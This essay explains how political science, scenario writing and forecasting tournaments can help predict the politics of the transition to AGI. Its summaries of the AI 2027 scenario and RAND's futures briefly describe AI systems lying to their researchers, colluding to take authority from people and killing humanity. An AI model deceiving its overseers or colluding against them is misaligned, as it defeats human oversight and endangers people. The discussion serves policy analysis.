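# How political and social science can help predict the transition to artificial general intelligence

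## The political questions and why they are hard to answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most cognitive work of economic or military value at least as well as people. Political and social scientists who study its arrival want to know how states, companies and the public will behave as it appears and spreads. They usually rely on evidence from the past, such as votes, wars, laws and regimes. Little such evidence exists for AGI, so much of their work is deciding which older findings still apply and how far to trust them.

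Sources define AGI differently. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, according to Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) requires performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. A system could meet OpenAI's definition but not Hassabis's, so a treaty or law that took effect "at AGI" would apply under one definition and not the other.

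The transition is the period from today's systems to a world in which AGI exists and is in wide use. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of improving AI, which could speed up progress sharply. Infobae reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described automating the work of an AI researcher as one of the company's goals. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while elections, hearings and human deliberation kept their old pace. They calculate that at ten times the historical speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to choose his response. The missile crisis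 comparison is a thought experiment, and the acceleration is a projection from trends in AI inputs. If the projection is even roughly right, which institutions have time to act will depend on how long the transition lasts.

In autumn 2026, estimates of when AGI will arrive run from "already" to the middle of the century. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither offered a definition or a test. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in August that the company would have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, whereas in December 2025 he said five to ten, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level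 AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Among the sceptics, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares influential projections, including the scenario AI 2027, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than the projections imply, and that the gap is growing. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which uses a strict definition, gives a median date of 2050, as Lee (2026) notes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"). The estimates differ partly because people disagree about the facts and partly because they use the term differently. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, observes that the meaning of the term has shifted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) declines to give a definitive date and aims instead to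 separate the substantive disputes from the confusion over definitions.

### Five questions

Predicting the transition requires answers to five political questions: who controls development; whether rivals race, fight or agree; how publics and legislatures respond; what an accident changes; and who holds power inside countries once human labour matters less. All five appear in some form in *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda by a scholar of international politics who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford at the time. *AI Governance* divides the field into the technical landscape (what AI can do, when, and how safely), AI politics (how firms, governments, publics and researchers pursue their interests) and AI ideal governance (what these groups would build if they could cooperate). The five questions fall mostly under AI politics, but their answers also depend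 on the technical landscape.

Frontier developers are currently private companies. A government could leave them alone, regulate them, finance them, impose secrecy on their research or take them over. Dafoe calls treating AI research as a matter of national security "securitization", and he asked how probable it is, under what circumstances it would happen, and whether it would come before or after the decisive capabilities. A useful answer would name the kind of control, the events likely to trigger it and the stage at which it comes. A prediction that "the state will get involved" is too vague to plan with, because states are already involved, sometimes in ways that no list of policy instruments would include. According to the commentator thezvi in *AI #196*, President Trump intervened in the autumn of 2026 to reinstate Huang at Nvidia after a steep market fall.

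In a technology race, as Dafoe defines it, relative advantage brings large gains, so each side has a reason to give up safety or transparency for speed. A state that expects to lose may consider a preventive attack to stop its rival from becoming stronger later, but the same fear might also lead it to negotiate. Decision-makers need to know how large the leader's margin is, how well each side can observe the other, whether inspectors could verify a limit, and which combination of these makes each outcome likely. Dafoe thought it plausible and important that races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, but he treated this as an open question and cited an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which the race is most intense when the racers are far apart.

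Dafoe's leading example on publics and legislatures was Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. American intelligence knew of Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the launch was not significant. But within months the United States had reoriented its technology policy and created the research agency now known as DARPA. A useful prediction would therefore cover salience (how important an issue is to voters, as distinct from what they think about it), which groups mobilise, and how long alarm takes to become law. It would also have to allow for companies that try to write the law themselves. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has published a five-part vision of what AI legislation should contain.

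The agenda gives less space to accidents, which Dafoe discusses mainly in the technical part. One of the views he lists on how hard it is to make AI safe is that companies' incentives are imperfect now but will improve after a few accidents lead to consumer pressure, lawsuits and regulation. He notes in a footnote that this view assumes recoverable accidents are sufficiently likely to happen before unrecoverable ones. To test the view, researchers would want to know what size and kind of harm changes policy in which countries, how long attention to an accident lasts, and whether the resulting rules address its cause or only its most visible feature.

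The question about power inside countries arises because rulers depend on the people who work and fight for them, and AI could reduce that dependence. Dafoe expects human-level AI to keep shrinking labour's share of national income, which would increase inequality because capital is more unequally distributed than the value of labour. Autonomous weapons could also let a dictator repress a population without the consent of officers and soldiers, who have historically been one check on leaders. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the extreme case as human takeover by whoever controls superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The economic and coercive changes could happen separately, since a country could keep most of its jobs and still automate its police. A useful answer would therefore estimate separately how large each change must be to weaken elections or courts, and name signs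 that appear early enough to act on.

Dafoe thought that domestic politics, including public opinion and inequality, was generally less relevant if AGI came within ten years. Eight years later, developers speak of AGI arriving in two or three years, which makes his judgement important, and it looks only partly right. Changes in labour's share of income may well take longer than that to reshape a regime, but public opinion can affect politics sooner, as his own example of Sputnik shows.

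Later work has also found the research uneven. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* reports more organised work on characterising the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. In *AI governance and strategy*, Barnard and Robertson mainly call for better empirical work. They knew of many case studies of individual regulatory regimes, but no statistical estimate of how much a new agency or federal rule lowers accident rates on average. They also found that most academic work on international governance concerned firms moving to countries with laxer rules, and less of it concerned states racing each other. They wrote when President Biden's executive order on AI was still recent, so some of these gaps may have narrowed. But *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still calls for more effort to map the possible effects of advanced AI on society, which suggests that the broader gap remains. *Making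 AI Inevitable* (2025) partly blames universities, where the disciplines best placed to study long-run technological change often dismiss such questions, especially when they seem to come from the technology industry.

### Four obstacles

No earlier technology resembles AGI closely enough to serve as a template. The usual comparison is nuclear technology, and in the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe explained how AI differs from it. Nuclear energy was useful but not crucial, whereas AI looks like a general-purpose technology, one that many industries adopt and build on, as they did with electricity, so the economic incentive to develop it is much stronger. AI is also harder to control. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American study, identified the steps in the nuclear cycle that a country has little reason to take unless it is considering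 a bomb, and those were the steps to control. An AI agent built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one, so inspectors have no comparable list of steps to control.

Even when a precedent fits, there is usually only one. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report inspired the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and the plan failed. Dafoe puts most of the blame on Stalin and the Soviet Union, and warns that the episode was not a clean natural experiment (an event that happens to separate otherwise similar cases, so that researchers can compare them). The failure is strong evidence about a treaty on AI if no Soviet leader could have accepted the plan, but weak evidence if a different leader would have. A single case cannot show which of these is true, and more archival work on it may not either.

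Technical and political uncertainty also increase each other. Nobody knows how long it will take to make a very capable system safe, or how much doing so will reduce its performance. Dafoe describes a view that the problem would be manageable if developers had two years to work on it once the system exists, and almost impossible if they did not. Whether a developer gets those two years depends on how close its rivals are and on whether governments can agree to wait. Governments will be more willing to wait if they believe the safety problem is hard. An analyst therefore cannot finish the technical forecast before considering the politics.

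Finally, a prediction can change the behaviour it predicts, which social scientists call reflexivity. Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world was often cited as evidence that an arms race had begun. As Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris, the remark seems to have been an off-the-cuff comment to Russian students about their science projects, at a televised event where Putin also said that Russia would share its AI with the world. The news agency AP picked out the one sentence, and serious national security thinkers took it up. Such a claim can affect governments even when no race exists. If one government thinks that another believes AI to be strategic, it has to worry about what the other will do, even if it doubts the belief itself. Developers' forecasts can also be meant to influence people as well as inform them. Hassabis has acknowledged, according to Tom's Guide,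 that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. His dates may be sincere, but they are also an attempt to influence policy.

### Three tests for evidence

Given these obstacles, every kind of evidence, from a regression to a wargame, has to face the same three tests.

One question is whether a study shows what it claims. Barnard and Robertson mention a study of voluntary safety standards in other industries that uses case studies and does not statistically estimate the standards' effect on accidents. It can show how the standards came about and how companies used them, but not how many accidents they prevented.

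A sound finding may still not apply to AGI. Whether a finding applies beyond the cases studied is a question of external validity, and the answer usually depends on the reference class, the set of past cases with which researchers compare the new one. Dafoe listed arms races, patent races, electrification and industrialisation as possible comparisons for an AI race, and asked how each one fails. The problem arises even within AI. Naam argues that evaluators favour tasks that a machine can mark as success or failure, and that results on those tasks overstate what the same systems do in ordinary research, which is messier. If benchmark results do not reliably apply to ordinary work, a finding about atomic bombs or power looms needs an explicit argument for why it should apply to AGI.

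Finally, a finding should be checkable before anyone needs it. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027" and gives no definition. Lee objects that it is unclear how anyone would grade this a year later. The report's more specific predictions are easier to grade, and Benaich scored his ten from the year before as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the vagueness serves a purpose, because promises set in an undefined future are nearly impossible to verify now but keep attracting money and political attention. Academic theories can have the same defect without any commercial motive. A theory of what governments do just before AGI is of little help if only the event itself can confirm it. It becomes useful when it also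 implies something smaller and earlier, such as which companies should already be facing export controls or demands for official access to unreleased models.

*Making AI Inevitable* argues that the questions behind the AI debate may never be fully answerable. This is probably true of questions about the political order that might exist decades after AGI. It applies less to a question such as what a legislature will do in the year after a serious accident, because earlier accidents provide some evidence and the answer will be known within a single term of office.

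## Written scenarios and how they have held up

A scenario is a connected story of how events could unfold, with or without an estimate of its probability. Writers usually build scenarios in one of two ways. Some write a single storyline, period by period, and ask at each point what would most likely happen next. Others pick a few uncertain variables, such as how many countries build AGI and who gains power from it, and write a short scenario for each combination. A single storyline shows how one decision leads to another but follows only one path, while a set of short scenarios covers more outcomes but usually explains less about how the world would reach them.

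### AI 2027

The most widely discussed storyline is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), whose lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on trends in computing power and benchmarks, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Separate background forecasts support the technical claims about timelines, the speed of progress, the goals of AI systems and the security of developers, but none supports the claims about what presidents and party leaders would do.

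China makes the first large political move in mid-2026, when its leadership, short of advanced chips, starts to nationalise AI research. The best researchers gradually merge into a collective led by a fictional company, DeepCent, and most new chips go to a guarded zone beside a nuclear power plant. Early in 2027 the leading American developer, the fictional OpenBrain, trains a model that triples the pace of the company's research on algorithms. OpenBrain keeps the model from the public but shows it to the government. The President considers nationalising the company, but his advisers from the technology industry talk him out of it, and he only adds security terms to its military contract. Chinese spies then steal the model. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage.

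During the summer, OpenBrain's American rivals lobby for regulation that would slow it down, but the company already has the President's support. In July it announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheap version. 25% of Americans approve of the company and 60% disapprove, yet the White House continues the race while offering job training and unemployment insurance. By August, officials have contingency plans to give OpenBrain its rivals' data centres and to attack Chinese data centres. China, which is losing the race, approaches American diplomats about arms control without success.

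Researchers then discover that OpenBrain's AI has been lying to them, and the news leaks. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing, the government deploys the AI throughout the military, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the United States merges its leading projects and brings in outside researchers, who help build a superintelligence that obeys a small committee of executives and officials. The committee happens to use its power fairly well. Both endings depend on a choice by a few people who, as the authors note, would lose a lot of power by slowing down.

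### Pace and politics

Later corrections to AI 2027 mostly concern speed. When the scenario was published, its writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, an AI that does all of a top engineer's coding faster and more cheaply, was 2030. In July 2025 the team revised their model, which made its median for the superhuman coder a year and a half later. In early 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. As a rough illustration, the scenario has the superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 35 months, until early 2028.

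These grades offer little evidence about the scenario's political predictions, because the chapters on 2025 contain almost no politics. They describe unreliable AI agents, enormous data centres and a company that reassures the government about safety. Most of the political events are set in 2027 and cannot be graded yet.

The main political prediction whose date has passed is that China would turn towards AGI in mid-2026, and it looks too strong. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. It describes China's approach as a messy mix that is still developing. Beijing could be hiding a programme from outside analysts, but in the scenario it brings the country's leading researchers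 together and prepares the world's largest computing cluster, which would be hard to conceal.

Diplomacy has also started earlier than in the story. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In *AI 2027*, American diplomats are still dismissing Chinese approaches in August 2027. But the channel commits neither side to anything, so the prediction that the two countries reach no agreement before superintelligence could still come true. Company claims about AGI have also come earlier. OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027, whereas OpenAI's president made much the same claim for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

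In a scenario written in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo correctly predicted sweeping controls on exports of AI chips. AI 2027 lists this among four successes from that scenario, and the other three are technical or financial. The scenario also got many things wrong, according to AI 2027. The export controls prediction is a reason to take his political judgement seriously, but one correct call is too small a record to show that he can predict how governments behave in a crisis.

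The most disputable political claim in *AI 2027* is that the race to superintelligence ends in war, a deal or effective surrender. This claim depends on the leader's advantage turning quickly into military dominance. CNAS disputes that, arguing that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a competitive cost, which might sometimes prove unworkable. If gaining military dominance takes years, the country in second place can copy, steal or adapt in the meantime, and it has much less reason to choose between fighting and giving in.

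The scenario has also become part of the politics it describes. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read it, including the American Vice President, JD Vance. The authors deny that they hoped to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope the events never happen. When an interviewer asked Vance about a pause in AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. SE Gyges, in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, says this proves that the story failed to make officials consider a pause and left them thinking about the arms race. The interview is weak evidence of that, since Vance may have held this view before he read the scenario. It does show that a reader can accept the story's account of an arms race and reject the authors' warning about it.

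Kokotajlo's team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of what it thinks should happen. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway automated AI research, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The team has now described one world in which Washington ignores Chinese approaches and another in which the two governments let each other check compliance. The important question for predicting the transition is what would move the two governments from the first position to the second.

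### Grids of futures

The research organisation RAND built its grid to cover a wide range of outcomes. For *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature, drafted futures, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them into eight. One axis of the grid is whether several actors race closely or a single actor leads, and the other is who gains power. The team chose futures for the size of their impact rather than their probability. The table lists each future and its main political assumption.

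| Result | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: allies keep up joint export controls | *The New '90s*: Washington takes direct control of development and manages the social disruption |
| Its adversaries gain | *Cold War 2*: neither power will risk cooperating | *Authoritarian Advantage*: China absorbs the disruption and America does not |
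| Both lose power | *The Wild Frontier*: states fail to control chips and models | *The AGI Coup*: people hand over authority to systems that collude |
| Development halts | *The Corked Bottle*: an accident leads to a treaty, and both powers cheat | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China risks war to avoid permanent decline |

Pavel and colleagues state many of these assumptions openly, which is the main strength of their work. They concede, for example, that quarrels among allies would undermine the first future, and that following closely behind the leader might bring most of the benefits of AGI. They borrowed the practice of stating assumptions from assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which planners list what a plan depends on and choose signposts that would show an assumption failing.

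The scenarios seldom explain why governments would make the choices each outcome requires. In *The Corked Bottle*, a large AI malfunction damages critical infrastructure and the powers respond with a treaty, but they could instead blame each other, or ban one product and continue developing AI. In *The New '90s*, policymakers simply find policies that keep the disruption under control. *Authoritarian Advantage* relies on AI advisers loyal to the dictator who tell him the truth, although the developers in *The AGI Coup* cannot control their systems at all. Only the war scenario has much historical support, including Pearl Harbor, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear facilities. However, China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and close economic ties to its rival.

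The grid's axes also limit what it can explain. Pavel and colleagues treat centralisation as the main driver of the outcome, but they acknowledge that export controls and other government decisions affect how centralised development is. A government's choice can therefore be both a cause and a result within the same future. The choice of interviewees is also a serious limitation when the outcome is political, because they were mainly AI experts who, Pavel and colleagues warn, may have paid more attention to technical factors than to other influences.

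*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes four scenarios that differ in what governments decide to do, and uses them to organise about 400 research questions. MIRI is a nonprofit that thinks building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. In *Off Switch and Halt*, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and later use them. In *US National Project*, the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. In *Light-Touch*, private companies keep developing AI as they do today. In *Threat of Sabotage*, states keep progress slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects.

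The agenda rates the halt as low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and the national project as high risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule. These ratings assume each scenario has already come about and leave out the chance of getting there. A halt depends on political will that MIRI says may not exist. If governments tried for a halt and failed, they might end up with a treaty that some states ignore, which could be more dangerous than the halt's low ratings suggest. The agenda's best political prediction is about *Light-Touch*, which MIRI expects to break down because governments will take more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. This prediction includes a reason for the change and can be checked before AGI arrives.

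Authors who favour one future may also narrow the choices that readers consider. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared a text by MIRI, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute concerned with AI's present harms. They argue that policy is pushed towards extremes, such as central control or no regulation, by stories that treat the path of technology as fixed. They read one text from each group and did not check whether any of them influenced a law, so the study shows how the arguments work but not how much influence they have.

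The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* had wider participation. The project, an international network of futurists, first put 22 questions to 55 AGI leaders. It then asked 335 people from 65 countries to assess 40 possible rules and five models of global governance. Five authors, including the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the project's Jerome Glenn, have each written a scenario that runs to 2035. The scenarios range from failed to successful governance and are still in peer review. Each one starts from an assumed political result, so its author has to explain separately why governments would adopt the rules and obey them. The survey answers do not provide that explanation, because experts' opinions of a rule do not show whether a government that fears its rivals would accept it.

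Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* also allows for a plateau, in which technical limits confine AI to useful but narrow applications. Each of CFG's scenarios has two endings, so readers can see that the same technology may lead to different results.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered a broader alternative in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, but to take decades to do so. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, and hospitals, banks and armies have to change how they work before the products have much effect. Change is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and managers demand evidence first. They expect people to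 stay in charge and to spend more of their work directing and checking AI.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the politics of AI will look fairly ordinary. Courts, unions and the agencies that already regulate medicine or finance will make most of the decisions, one industry at a time and with elections in between, rather than a president and a few executives settling the future in a single week. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect competitive pressure to differ between industries. They point out that in self-driving cars, the more cautious Waymo outlasted Uber's and Cruise's programmes. They want governments to build resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm, and they oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

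This view concerns adoption, so better models alone would not refute it. Rapid adoption by AI developers would be a harder test. An AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for a regulator or a customer, and that is where the acceleration in *AI 2027* begins. A frightened government could also suspend the rules that normally slow adoption. *AI 2027* allows for some of this friction. In the scenario, bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the Defense Department's use of OpenBrain's models in late 2026, but in the race ending the government deploys AI throughout the military within about a year. Which account is better depends largely on whether fear of China could lead the government to remove those obstacles so quickly, and neither the scenario nor the essay settles that.

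### Detail and probability

Every added event makes a story less likely as a whole. Consider six steps from *AI 2027*: China centralises its research, steals a leading model, suffers American retaliation and fails to get a treaty, after which OpenBrain races on and the military deploys its AI. Suppose each step is 80% likely, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is

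0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26,

or about 26%. At 90% a step it would be 53%, and at 70% only 12%. An author can therefore think every turn in the plot likely and still expect the story as a whole to be wrong.

Readers tend to overestimate the probability of detailed scenarios, because detail makes a story easier to picture. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

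The arithmetic applies to the exact story, not to each claim in it. China could obtain American technology without stealing a model, and developers could neglect safety even if nothing were stolen. A general claim, such as that developers are less careful when their lead is narrow, may be far more probable than any one story that includes it. Readers of *AI 2027* should therefore judge its general claims separately from its dates and events.

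### Scenarios as tests of plans

Scenarios can be worth planning for even if they are improbable. Armies prepare for unlikely invasions because being unprepared would be too dangerous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends preparing for AGI in the same way, with plans for several futures and concrete triggers for revising them, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research. This reasoning is a good defence of RAND's eight futures but only a partial defence of *AI 2027*, which was meant to be accurate.

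Robust decision making turns this idea into a procedure. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts list the available policies, the goals and the uncertain facts, then use a computer model to estimate how each policy would do in thousands of possible futures. In each future they measure a policy's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy for that future. They look for the conditions in which a promising policy fails badly, change the policy to protect against them, and run the model again. They want a policy that does tolerably well across many futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

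Suppose, for example, that a government can take over its AI developers, leave them alone, or inspect them and keep the power to step in. The scores, out of 100, are invented.

| Policy | Score if AGI comes fast | Score if AGI comes slowly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over | 90 | 20 | 75 |
| Leave alone | 10 | 95 | 80 |
| Inspect, with power to step in | 70 | 80 | 20 |

Inspection is not the best policy in any single scenario, but its largest regret is far smaller than that of any other policy. It also has the highest average score whenever the probability of fast AGI is between 20% and 75%. Officials could therefore agree on inspection even if they disagree widely about timelines.

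Pavel and colleagues place their work in this tradition, but they test no policies against their eight futures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) comes closer in spirit, arguing that the United States should give priority to avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and should keep its long-term options open. The full method is harder to apply to politics than to something like water supply, because other countries may react to the policy being tested. If the United States takes over its own AI companies, for example, China may well respond. The model needs a rule for that response, and a wrong rule can make a dangerous policy look safe in every future.

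### What would make a political scenario convincing

*AI 2027* describes a failed Chinese approach to American officials, who prefer a larger lead to a treaty. Like most political scenarios, it leaves out the detail that would make such a refusal convincing. A convincing version would name the officials who can refuse, describe what they believe about the size of the lead and the chance of detecting cheating, and cite earlier cases in which people with similar beliefs accepted or rejected an agreement. It would also give a probability for the refusal and follow the branch in which they accept, with the technology advancing at the same speed, so that readers could see how much the political choice matters.

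The scenario should also imply something that people can check well before the crisis. If American officials value their lead above any agreement, we would expect them to keep the inspection of data centres off the agenda of the channel that Trump and Xi ordered in May 2026. If they put it on the agenda and send people with the authority to negotiate, the refusal is less likely, and so is everything in the story that depends on it.

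## Forecasts by experts, crowds and AI systems

A forecast attaches a probability to a defined event, such as a 30% chance that Congress will pass a particular law by the end of next year. When the date comes, anyone can compare the probability with what happened, which is rarely possible with a scenario. The think tank fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than 100 books and articles, found strong evidence that some forecasting methods improve accuracy. It found little evidence for scenario exercises, whose practitioners have shown little interest in testing them.

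### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a probability of 0.8 scores 0.8² = 0.64, and one who gave it 0.2 scores 0.04. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

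Forecasters do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. If a person thinks an event has probability *p* but reports *f*, the score to expect is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *f* equals *p*.

Forecasters need two skills to score well. The first is calibration, which means giving probabilities that match how often events happen. Events given a 20% chance, for example, should happen about 20% of the time. The second is distinguishing cases where the event will happen from cases where it will not. A forecaster who gives every country the same average chance of a coup may be perfectly calibrated but cannot identify which countries are in danger.

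The Brier score is a poor way to judge forecasts of rare disasters. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98 and one who gave it 0.01% scores 0.9998, which is almost the same. Their logarithmic scores, calculated as minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, differ much more, at 4.6 for the first forecaster and 9.2 for the second.

### Political forecasts up to a few years ahead

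The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the best-known study of political forecasting, *Expert Political Judgment*, in 2005. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism, and had collected more than 82,000 predictions by 2003. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each expert rated from 0 to 10 how likely three possible outcomes were, for example that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The main questions were about outcomes one, three or five years ahead.

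In Tetlock's research on political forecasting, specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and they had trouble beating a simple extrapolation of past rates for changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. People without expertise did worse still, as Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. In a later paper with Christopher Karvetski and colleagues, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock rejects the common summary that experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock also compared "foxes", who draw on many ideas, with "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one. The best foxes' predictions explained 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%, according to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, and hedgehogs did worse inside their own field than outside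 it. This is a reason to distrust anyone who derives the whole politics of AGI from a single theory, such as the logic of arms races.

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, sponsored four forecasting tournaments with five university teams. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, studied more than a million forecasts by thousands of volunteers on over 500 events, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. They forecast, for example, who would be inaugurated as President of Russia in 2012. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team beat the simple average of the crowd's forecasts. The team trained its volunteers, had them work together, gave more weight to good forecasters and put the most accurate, whom it called superforecasters, in their own groups.

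Untrained volunteers were 36% more accurate than random guessing, and those with an hour of training were 41% more accurate, according to fp21. Regional specialists did no better than others on questions about their region, and people with access to classified information did no better than outsiders. The best forecasters were more open-minded and spent more time deliberating and updating. But AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that most forecasts in the tournament looked between one month and one year ahead. Skill at that range would help with a question such as whether American and Chinese officials will meet about AI before the summer, but it is weaker evidence that forecasters can predict what either government will do five years later.

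### Political forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock also ran a small test over longer periods. He asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. By 2022, Tetlock and colleagues could score even the 25-year answers. The table gives average Brier scores across the three periods. Its last column shows roughly what someone would have scored by always forecasting the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

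| Subject | Specialists | Other forecasters | Average rate every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it clearly better than non-specialists did, without raising more alarms. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Specialists in borders had no such advantage, and errors about borders grew about 2.5 times as fast as errors about proliferation when the forecast period lengthened.

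These results refute the claim that nobody can forecast politics over decades, but they rest on very few cases, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the period as placid. The specialists could also draw on four decades of experience with nuclear weapons. Nobody has comparable experience of how states behave around AGI, so forecasting that behavior may be more like the border questions, where expertise did not help.

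The same forecasters estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists gave 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had begun in the first decade, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. A good record in years without nuclear war is therefore weak evidence of who is right about the chance of a war over AGI.

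### The record on AI

The largest test involving AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock co-founded, recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The tournament had four stages of forecasting and discussion, and rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

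The institute has since scored the 38 of its 172 questions that have resolved, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four benchmarks, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and the experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had assigned 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. If this is treated as a yes-or-no question, those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

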